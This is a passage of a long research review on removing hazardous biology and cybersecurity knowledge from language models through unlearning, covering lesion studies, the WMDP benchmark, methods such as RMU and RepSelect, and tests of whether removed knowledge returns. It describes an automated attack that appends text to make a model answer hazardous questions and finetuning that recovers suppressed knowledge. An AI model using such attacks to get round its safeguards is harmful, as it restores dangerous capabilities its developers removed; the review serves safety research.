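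A model's architecture may affect how localised the damage is. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model. The latter divides each feed-forward layer into 64 smaller networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of both models on speech from people with each type of aphasia and recorded which components contributed most to the training. Disabling those components in the original models produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disabling the same number at random. The links between components and symptoms were more localised in the mixture-of-experts model. However, its experts are separate by design, so this doesn't show that an ordinary model would develop the same divisions.

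*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* disputes the resemblance to human patients. The researchers damaged one weight matrix at a time in five models with about a billion parameters, instead of searching for a lesion that fits a diagnosis. They varied the layer and the severity of the damage, and collected 112,426 answers. They used another language model to check these answers and 6,000 samples of human speech for the same list of symptoms.

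All the symptoms on the list appeared in the damaged models, but at different rates than in people. Repetitive loops occurred in 43.4% of the models' answers and 10.9% of the human samples. Difficulty finding words occurred in 0.3% of the models' answers and 22.2% of the human samples. Symptoms tended to occur together in people, which is why clinicians can describe syndromes. In a smaller set of texts labelled by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

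Some of this difference probably comes from how the models generated text. The researchers had them choose the most probable token at every step, with no penalty for repetition, which they acknowledge can produce more loops. The search for Broca and Wernicke lesions used a penalty. The two studies also tested different things. The search showed that some lesion can usually make an answer resemble a given type of aphasia, while the other study showed that ordinary lesions rarely do.

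Larger models were also harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once. This suggests that larger models have more redundancy, which would make it harder to remove an ability by disabling a few parts.

Comparing individual test items gives more support to a partial resemblance. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added noise to the weights of a picture-naming model and compared its answers with those of 88 patients on 175 pictures. For six of eight types of response, the model and the patients tended to give that response to the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The two exceptions were errors that depend on the sounds of words, as Yang and colleagues had predicted, because the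 model has no stage for assembling speech sounds. The six correlations could partly reflect pictures that are hard for any damaged system to name, so they are not strong evidence that the model and the brain have similar parts.

Whether or not damaged models resemble patients, the heavy overlap between the heads involved in different language problems is discouraging for unlearning.

### Memorised text and reasoning

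In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated abilities without choosing them in advance. Their method depends on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction.

Reciting a memorised passage word for word usually depends on a few precise weight settings, so the model's loss on that passage curves sharply in certain directions. These directions differ from passage to passage. When Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, the effects of individual passages largely disappeared, while mechanisms that many texts use still produced noticeable curvature. They could therefore suppress memorised text by removing the directions with low average curvature.

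They edited each chosen weight matrix *W* as follows:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activity entering the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. From these records they calculated two sets of directions, *v*ⱼ for the inputs and *u*ᵢ for the outputs, with strengths *μ*ⱼ and *λ*ᵢ.
3. They rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. The size of a component is *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ, and its estimated curvature is *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ.
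4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this to three of the later layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the edit, it could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and afterwards only 3.4%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
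|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one math word problem, the edit damaged the model's calculation but not the reasoning around it. The task was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

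General damage is unlikely to explain all of this. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, but a general loss of capacity should have harmed difficult logic problems as well as simple sums, and some logic scores improved. The result is still a single dissociation, because Merullo and colleagues found no edit that harmed logic and spared arithmetic. They are unsure why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

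This division differs from the one Han and colleagues found. Their formal reasoning domain contains both arithmetic and logic, and ablating the top neurons for one task in that domain harmed the others on average. Merullo and colleagues' edit separated arithmetic from logic. The apparent boundaries between a model's abilities therefore depend partly on how an experimenter intervenes.

The edit separates knowledge by how widely the model uses it, not by subject. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%. Such an edit might remove obscure facts about enhancing viruses, but it would probably also remove equally obscure facts about vaccines. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

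### Separation within a domain

The third premise holds reasonably well for broad abilities if it means only partial modularity. Ablation can damage a model's grammar much more than its reasoning, or its reasoning much more than its grammar. Editing can remove most memorised text while sparing logic. The evidence that models are organised much like the brain is weaker, since Hanna and colleagues found no unified language network and the lesioned models rarely showed the combinations of symptoms seen in patients.

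But unlearning requires separation within a domain, and Han and colleagues' main result is less encouraging on this point. Their average loss of 25.9 points excludes the task used to choose the neurons, so it fell entirely on other tasks in the same domain. In an unlearning experiment, this would count as collateral damage on the adjacent set. Vaccine design and virus enhancement are more alike than many of the tasks in one of these domains, such as sorting numbers and judging a syllogism. If vaccine design and virus enhancement share neurons to a similar extent, ablating the most important neurons for one would harm the other.

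Two closely related tasks can still use some different parts of a model. Hanna and colleagues tested models on naming a country's capital and on naming the country a capital belongs to. These tasks require nearly the same knowledge, yet their circuits had an overlap of 0.43. If the circuits were equally large, they shared about 60% of their connections. Removing a dangerous capability requires disabling only one part that the benign task can do without, so the unshared 40% might be enough.

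Hanna and colleagues did not test whether disabling the unshared connections would make a model lose one task and keep the other. Some of those connections might be replaceable, or might appear unshared only because the method estimates importance imperfectly. Ablating the parts unique to each of two closely related tasks, one task at a time, would test whether either can be removed alone.

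## Attempts to unlearn hazardous knowledge after training

The argument's fourth premise is that dangerous and benign knowledge of the same subject can be separated. Since 2024, researchers have tested this premise by training finished models to do badly on hazardous material and measuring what else the models lose. Most of these researchers use the same exam questions.

### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25% on average. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668.

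A public test of how to build a weapon could help someone build one, so Li and colleagues asked about closely related knowledge, such as earlier steps towards a weapon or single components of one. They removed any question that the experts considered sensitive, but kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

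But this approach also brought some benign knowledge into the test. In the first release, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions were about viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on these vectors has significant benefits for gene therapy. A model that forgot everything in WMDP would lose some useful knowledge, however precise the unlearning method.

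### Scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains the idea simply: scramble the model's activations on hazardous text and leave them unchanged on other text. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a layer and a random direction **u**, which stays the same throughout.
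2. They run hazardous text through the model and measure how far the activations at that layer are from *c***u**, where *c* is a large number.
3. They run ordinary text through the model and measure how far the activations are from those of the original model.
4. They adjust the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, then repeat the process with more text.

The training minimises this loss:

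*L* = mean ‖*h*(forget) − *c***u**‖² + *α* · mean ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* is the changed model's activation vector for a token, *h*₀ is the original model's, and *α* sets the importance of keeping benign activations the same.

When a model modified with RMU processes text about enhancing a virus, its later layers receive a large, meaningless vector and can't compute an answer from it. RMU doesn't change those later layers, so any facts stored there could still be intact. Its precision is limited by how well the early layers distinguish hazardous text from benign text.

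Li and colleagues built the forget set from passages about hacking on the software site GitHub and the biology papers behind the WMDP questions. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the two sets clearly differed in content. They explain that training on similar material can reteach the model the removed knowledge. This was an early sign that hazardous biology and ordinary biology are hard to separate.

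### Damage to virology and computer security

The first release used an earlier version of the method, called CUT, which pushed activations along a direction based on keywords instead of a random one. Li and colleagues tested it on two models, Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B-Chat. They measured benign knowledge with MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
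|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology (MMLU) | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

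Both hazardous scores fell almost to the level of guessing, while the overall MMLU score fell by less than four points. RMU did much better than the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr, all of which removed less hazardous knowledge and did more general damage. RMU gave similar results on Yi, where the hazardous biology score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%, the hazardous cybersecurity score from 49.7% to 29.0%, and the MMLU score from 72.6% to 70.6%.

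But both models also lost nearly all their knowledge of virology. If a score of 25% counts as no knowledge, Yi lost 88% of its knowledge of hazardous biology and 91% of its knowledge of virology. Li and colleagues describe the lost virology as introductory, so it was basic knowledge that a vaccine researcher would need.

Before unlearning, Zephyr scored slightly lower in college computer science than in virology, but unlearning lowered its computer science score by only 3 points and its virology score by 29.5. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the loss in virology, and general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the loss of hazardous biology knowledge. Unlearning produced a single dissociation between virology and other subjects, but it didn't separate dangerous virology from benign virology.

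Yi's computer security score fell by 38 points, even though that subject was much easier for the model than the hazardous cybersecurity questions. Its college computer science score fell too, by 15 points, so the damage spread further through computing than through biology.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless subjects, removing each one from Zephyr and testing a related subject:

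| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Related subject | Score on related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

Unlearning law also removed most of Zephyr's knowledge of jurisprudence. Unlearning physics appeared to spare mathematics, but Zephyr's mathematics score was less than 10 points above chance to begin with, so it couldn't have fallen much.

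TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems* reports that the researchers didn't try to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities. This was because they judged that dangerous knowledge is much more tightly intertwined with general knowledge in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and that dangerous chemistry knowledge could do less damage.

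Li and colleagues suggest limiting the harm to legitimate users by giving the public the model that has undergone unlearning and approved researchers the original. A vaccine laboratory could then use a model with its virology knowledge intact, but this relies on checking who the users are, not on separating hazardous knowledge from benign knowledge.

### RMU on later models

RMU has worked less well on some newer models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge, both adjusted for guessing, so a method has to do well on both to score high. RMU raised this combined score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral but barely changed it for Llama (0.29 before and after), Qwen (0.30 before and after) or Olmo (0.27 to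 0.28).

Atil and colleagues then changed the loss to compare the directions of activation vectors instead of the distances between them, and let the training process adjust *α*. This raised the scores to 0.43 for Mistral, 0.33 for Qwen and 0.35 for Olmo. Llama's score fell to 0.00, the score the formula gives when general knowledge drops to the level of guessing.

The right balance between forgetting and retaining varies greatly between models. Li and colleagues set *α*, which controls this balance, to 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi. A method that needs this much tuning could look better or worse depending on how much effort researchers spend on tuning.

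### Avoiding shared directions

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that unlearning often damages other capabilities because it changes directions of activity that the model also uses for benign text. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found the 50 directions along which activity varied most as the model read hazardous biology. The same directions accounted for 36.4% of the variation on benign text. They represented broad ideas such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and common words such as "the". Directions with less variation responded to more specific hazardous details.

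Their method, RepSelect, therefore makes most of its changes along the weaker directions:

1. They briefly train a small set of extra weights on the forget set, so that the model expresses the unwanted knowledge or behaviour more strongly.
2. They run the forget set through the model once and calculate how each feed-forward weight would have to change to make the hazardous text less probable.
3. They find the 512 strongest directions in these proposed changes.
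4. They shrink the changes along those directions, with the strongest shrinking most.
5. They apply what remains in a single update and discard the extra weights.

For an activation vector **a**, step 4 is equivalent to

**a**′ = **a** − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨**a**, **v**ᵢ⟩ **v**ᵢ

Here **v**ᵢ is one of the 512 directions, λᵢ is its strength, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest direction. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 5% of its original size. The method shrinks the output side of each weight matrix in the same way.

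Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods, including RMU, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. To make the comparison fair, they set the same limit on how much each method could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. They measured the average probability that the model assigned to each token of the correct hazardous answer. In one comparison on Llama, RepSelect reduced this probability from 0.160 to 0.017, while the best older method reduced it only to 0.136 and RMU to 0.159. On Qwen, RepSelect reduced it from 0.067 to 0.023.

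MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge of virology. If the overall score fell by two points and the whole loss came from the biology and health subjects, which make up about 15% of the exam, the average score in those subjects would have fallen by about 13 points. Wikipedia text is no better a test, since most of it is about other things. The benign tests used alongside the hazardous biology questions were therefore less specialised than those questions and not matched to them in difficulty.

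A smaller experiment shows more directly that similar facts can be separated. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the weight changes that would erase "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped 84% with those for facts about other capitals, but only 7–10% with those for facts such as "water contains hydrogen". Sondej and colleagues used a fact about Italy's capital to identify the rows and columns of a weight matrix that facts about capitals share, and left them out of the update. This reduced the damage to a fact about Spain's capital from 33% to 5% of the intended effect on France's.

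This gives some support to the fourth premise, because two facts of the same form turned out to be largely separable. But neither fact depends on the other, since one can name the capital of Spain without knowing the capital of France. Vaccine design and virus enhancement rely on many of the same facts, and no choice of rows and columns could remove a shared fact from one task and leave it available to the other.

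### Protecting benign activity

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, the method that Ronchetti proposed for dual-use knowledge, starts with what the model should keep. Ronchetti ran 2,076 benign questions through each model, each one the counterpart of a hazardous question, and found a subspace that contained 95% of the resulting activity. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of unit length that span this subspace, then

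*P* = *I* − *VV*ᵀ

removes everything inside it. Ronchetti changes each weight matrix from *W* to *W* + Δ*WP*. For any activity **h** inside the benign subspace, *P***h** = 0, so the change has no effect. Activity outside the subspace has no such protection.

The benign subspace took up only 8% of the dimensions on average in the layers Ronchetti edited, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning. Ronchetti tested two versions of the method on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One version trained the models to predict hacking text badly. With 95% of benign activity protected, it gave these results:

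| Model | Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | All of MMLU | Benign requests answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.8% |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed in three of the models. Granite lost 77% of its above-chance score on hazardous knowledge, but also 73% of its above-chance score on MMLU, which looks like general damage.

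The last column is a very easy test of benign ability because it counts any reply except a refusal, even a wrong one. Granite scored almost perfectly on it after losing most of its general knowledge. A model could do equally well while giving useless advice about vaccines.

The method did change how some models responded to hazardous requests. Qwen answered 22.5% of them before and 3.9% afterwards, while SmolLM3 almost never refused either before or after. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly encourages refusal and doesn't erase facts. E.V.R.'s behavior likewise changed while his knowledge remained.

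The hazardous knowledge could have survived for at least two reasons. It may depend on the directions that Ronchetti protected as benign, or it may be stored mostly outside the attention layers that Ronchetti edited, which were all in the last quarter of each model. The second version of the method, which subtracts hazardous directions without any training, doesn't show which reason is correct. When Ronchetti raised the share of benign activity protected in Granite from 90% to 99%, the model's MMLU score after the edit rose from 35.0% to 47.9%, but its hazardous score also rose, from 28.7% to 36.0%.

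*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a related method left Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B with lower scores on hazardous knowledge than RMU did, and slightly higher scores on MMLU. Its benign test focused on MMLU topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which makes it more relevant than the whole exam. But it averaged the scores across topics, so a good score in college biology could offset a bad one in virology.

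### Whether it helps to locate the knowledge first

If hazardous knowledge has its own place in a model, finding that place should make the knowledge easier to remove. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using harmless abilities. One of these abilities was working out who receives something, such as completing "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna".

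The study used eight existing methods to find the ten most important components for each ability in Llama-3.2-1B, then added noise to those components. It also tested a new method, SCALPEL, which trains a small change to the weights until the model assigns about equal probability to right and wrong answers. Penalties during training keep the change small, concentrate it in a few places, and limit its effect on general text. The change to each weight matrix has a rank of two, so it depends on only two directions in the input.

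For the task about Anna and Tom, some of the results were:

| Method | Loss of accuracy (points) | Perplexity | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Difference in average activity | 18 | 210 | 5% |
| Causal tracing | 38 | 104 | 4% |
| Attribution patching | 30 | 19.7 | 25% |
| SCALPEL | 43 | 11.2 | 49% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Causal tracing found components that mattered for the task, but adding noise to them ruined almost everything else. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used to find their neurons, also caused heavy damage. SCALPEL also changed only ten components, so much of the difference must have come from how it changed them.

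SCALPEL lowered scores on the other four abilities by only 20 to 28 points. When Fu and colleagues removed common-sense reasoning from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 10 to 38 points. Their benign test could also miss serious damage to a related ability, because a 48-point fall on one of its 24 tasks would lower the average by only two points if the other scores stayed the same.

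Li and colleagues' experiments also give little support for locating the knowledge before removing it. One of the older methods they tried, Selective Synaptic Dampening, finds weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them. In Zephyr, it left accuracy on hazardous biology questions at 50.2% and reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 40.7%. RMU, which locates only a suitable layer, did much better on both tests. Its random direction worked about as well as CUT's keyword-based direction.

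Sondej and colleagues benefited mainly from locating the shared activity that they wanted to avoid. Without the step that shrinks the strongest directions, their method failed to remove the knowledge within the damage limit. They now recommend a version that finds those directions using the retain set, because it performed better overall. This suggests that knowing what benign text depends on is more useful than knowing where hazardous knowledge is stored, although Ronchetti's results show that it isn't always enough.

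None of these researchers knew in advance where a model stored the knowledge they wanted to remove. When a localised edit fails, they can't tell whether they edited the wrong weights or whether editing the right ones would also have failed. A fairer test would use a model with knowledge deliberately stored in known weights.

### Side effects outside the subject

Some unlearning methods damage a model's ability to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, which rates replies on a ten-point scale. Zephyr scored 7.33 before unlearning and 7.10 after RMU, but only 1.43 and 1.00 after two of the older methods. Those two methods also left accuracy on hazardous biology questions at 43.8% and 59.5%, so they made the model nearly useless as an assistant without removing all of the hazardous knowledge.

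Li and colleagues also used an automated attack that searches for text to add to a hazardous question so that the model will answer it. The attack worked on the original Yi in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This resistance helps against attackers, but unlearning also lowered Yi's virology score almost to chance, so a doctor with a legitimate question might get gibberish too.

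An edit meant to remove hazardous knowledge can make a model answer more hazardous requests. Ronchetti's training-free version raised the share that Gemma answered from 30.6% to 40.9% when it protected 95% of benign activity. Qwen's share rose from 22.5% to 38.3% at the strictest setting, but hardly changed at 95%. Perhaps the edit weakened the signals that the models use to detect dangerous requests. If so, removing knowledge and preserving refusals can conflict, and researchers should test both after every edit.

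### Hazardous facts and hazardous skills

Some hazards depend on specific facts, such as the history of a weapons programme. Others come from using a general skill, such as finding flaws in software, for a harmful purpose. Attackers and defenders look for these flaws in much the same way.

A harmful task may require a fact that the benign task doesn't, in which case an engineer could remove that fact selectively. Li and colleagues think that a model could lose its knowledge of historical bioweapons programmes without becoming much worse at developing countermeasures. An engineer can't selectively remove a skill that attackers and defenders both use.

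RepSelect's best results are for facts. Sondej and colleagues used 189 biology questions and 298 cybersecurity questions with short answers. The biology questions came from a collection that excluded questions requiring skill. For the forget set, they restated each fact in simple sentences, and leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage. Their success therefore applies to knowledge that fits in a sentence, and a laboratory procedure with many steps and exceptions may be harder to isolate.

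Erasing even a simple fact in one language may leave it intact in another. In a small model, the weight changes for erasing the fact about Paris in English overlapped by only about 50% with those for German and Spanish, and much less with those for Russian and Portuguese. This comparison of possible changes was not a full unlearning experiment, but it suggests that researchers should test hazardous facts in several languages.

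There is much less evidence about skills. In the first release of WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions involve interpreting machine instructions, program functions or network traffic. RMU reduced the overall cybersecurity score almost to chance, but this doesn't show that the models had lost the skill. RMU scrambles activations on text that resembles the hacking passages in its forget set, so a model might still find a flaw in a program if the request looked like ordinary debugging. WMDP can't test this, because all its questions are multiple choice and none requires a model to carry out an attack.

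Fu and colleagues tried to remove general skills, such as translation and reasoning by analogy, but only partly reduced them and tested no hazardous ones. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons to remove coding as a whole, which would take the skill away from defenders as well as attackers. Neither experiment separates harmful uses of a skill from beneficial ones.

Reducing a model's tendency to behave badly may require a different method from removing its knowledge. When Atil and colleagues used their knowledge-removal method to reduce toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They reduced it by 6–24% by training the model to suppress a separate toxicity direction in each of several layers.

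Li and colleagues think biology is a more promising subject for unlearning than cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders can both use most cybersecurity knowledge. But enhancing a virus also takes troubleshooting skills that vaccine researchers need. Unlearning might remove the facts that are useful only for enhancement, which could still make enhancement harder for someone who doesn't already know them.

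## Whether a removed ability comes back

The fifth premise also requires that an ability stay gone once an intervention has removed it. Brain damage gives a reason to doubt that it will, because patients often regain abilities even though the destroyed tissue does not grow back.

### Recovery after brain damage

Language improves fastest in the first few months after a stroke, but *The multidimensional nature of aphasia recovery post-stroke* reports that at least 40% of people who have aphasia at first still have difficulties in the long term. Among people whose strokes were below the cortex, 73.6% of those tested a year later had near-normal language, according to *Characteristics and prognosis of language impairment in subcortical aphasia*. Patients often continue to improve after the first year, but earlier research had stopped there, so *Prognostic factors for long-term improvement from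 stroke-related aphasia with adequate linguistic rehabilitation* (Nakagawa, Sano and colleagues, 2019) studied 121 people who had at least two years of therapy.

A deficit recorded soon after damage is therefore weak evidence of a permanent loss. *A case of pure apraxia of speech after left hemisphere stroke* describes a man who, a month after his stroke, had mild trouble with grammar and apraxia of speech, which is difficulty planning the movements of speech. By three months his grammar had recovered, but the apraxia remained. A researcher who saw him only at one month would have recorded two impairments and missed the clear dissociation present at three months.

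Counts of recovered patients can also overstate recovery. In *Grey and white matter atrophy 1 year after stroke aphasia*, 12 of 24 people who had aphasia at three months no longer met the threshold for it at twelve months. But the median improvement was only one point on the test, and the group still did worse than stroke patients who had never had aphasia.

Some losses last, and the location of the damage helps determine which. *Multivariate lesion symptom mapping for predicting trajectories of recovery from aphasia* used early brain scans, initial severity and demographic details to predict about 60% of the variation in aphasia severity after a year.

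### Spare capacity and alternative routes

An ability can survive brain damage, or return after it, because the brain has spare capacity of the same kind (redundancy) or because a different structure can support the same function (degeneracy). The patient with Broca's aphasia who could no longer recall arithmetic facts but could work them out illustrates the idea of degeneracy, since two different processes led to the same answer.

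Removing part of one temporal lobe usually causes only mild memory problems, far less severe than H.M.'s after surgery on both. Each side may be a backup for the other, but Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*. They trained a network with two groups of hidden units, one for each hemisphere, to connect the names of 48 objects with their appearance. Damage to both groups was much worse than the same total damage to one, even when they retrained the network afterwards.

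In a simplified version, they measured how closely the pattern produced by an object's name matched the pattern produced by its picture. If *R*_L and *R*_R are the fractions of connections that survive on the left and right, and the match was perfect before the damage, their equations give an average match of

(*R*_L² + *R*_R²) / (*R*_L + *R*_R)

This produces the following values:

| Connections removed in total | All from one side | Half from each side |
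|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Damage both distorts and weakens a group's signal. When all the damage is in one group, the intact group therefore dominates, and destroying the rest of the damaged group improves the match. Schapiro and colleagues found no more redundancy between the two groups than within each, so backup copies don't explain the result in their networks, though they might contribute in the brain.

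The same article describes patients who had part of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. Most had normal accuracy on standard tests of meaning, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage. But they took two to three times as long as older healthy people, even on simple tasks.

These results also suggest how unlearning could appear more thorough than it is. A distorted signal can make a network answer incorrectly even when much of what it uses to produce correct answers still works. RMU's scrambled activations could have this effect.

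### Telling suppression from removal

A model can fail a test of hazardous knowledge because the knowledge is gone or because something stops the model from using it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an intermediate possibility, in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the correct year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the final weights give no clue to which year the model originally learned:

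*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

Here *θ* is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning process, *Y* is the answer, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can calculate whether a removed ability will come back in a large model, so evaluators train the model further and measure how much its performance recovers. If they train it on the removed material itself, the result is ambiguous, because the model may be learning the material from scratch. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), edited models reproduced a removed secret after one to three steps of training on that secret, but a model that had never seen it might also have learned it quickly.

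Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that don't help anyone to guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn a whole set, retrained it on 628 of the facts, and tested it on 157 others. If the model could answer the 157, it must have kept that knowledge, because the retraining had not supplied it. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

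They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. On three sets of facts from the model's original training, including a filtered version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept most benign performance. The rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

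Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they had taught the model shortly before removing them. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods, not far above chance. They suspect that late training makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Experiments that teach a model new facts and then remove them may therefore exaggerate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the original training.

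A high recovery rate shows that knowledge survived, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also can't be used for skills such as coding, which researchers can't divide into independent pieces because training on one programming task helps with others.

More recent results also show rapid recovery. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applied a similar test to 18 erased concepts, using paragraphs that did not contain the answers, and found that accuracy after RMU had finished recovering by the second pass through the text. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou retrained an RMU model on ten examples from the forget set. Ten examples are unlikely to have taught it many answers, but it then answered 48.4% of hazardous biology questions correctly,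 compared with 64.6% for the original model and 25% for guessing.

### Starting again in a new network

Many unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never seen the hazardous material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether that would be enough to keep a removed ability from coming back. They trained two models with 100 million parameters each, one on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical.

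When Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a new network from random weights to imitate the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though one retains much more of the removed ability.

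Distillation means training one model to imitate another. Lee and colleagues made unlearning last longer by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the unlearned model into a new network. The new network picked up the behaviour that the unlearned model still showed, but little of the ability that unlearning had hidden. It regained that ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model learning it for the first time.

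Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. They changed the weights from *θ* to

(1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. When *α* is zero, the old weights stay as they are. Raising *α* destroys more of them, which slows relearning but makes the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, for 60–80% of the computation.

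The results on WMDP were weaker. With a 2-billion-parameter model and *α* at 0.25, hazardous knowledge returned more slowly, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training. English and Korean are also much easier to separate than vaccine design and virus enhancement.

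### Distance from the original weights

*From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, links lasting removal to how far unlearning moves a model's weights. They studied image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten pictures. In one experiment, the pictures to be forgotten were unusual ones of aeroplanes. A model that had never seen them recognised just under half, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy on them down to about that level.

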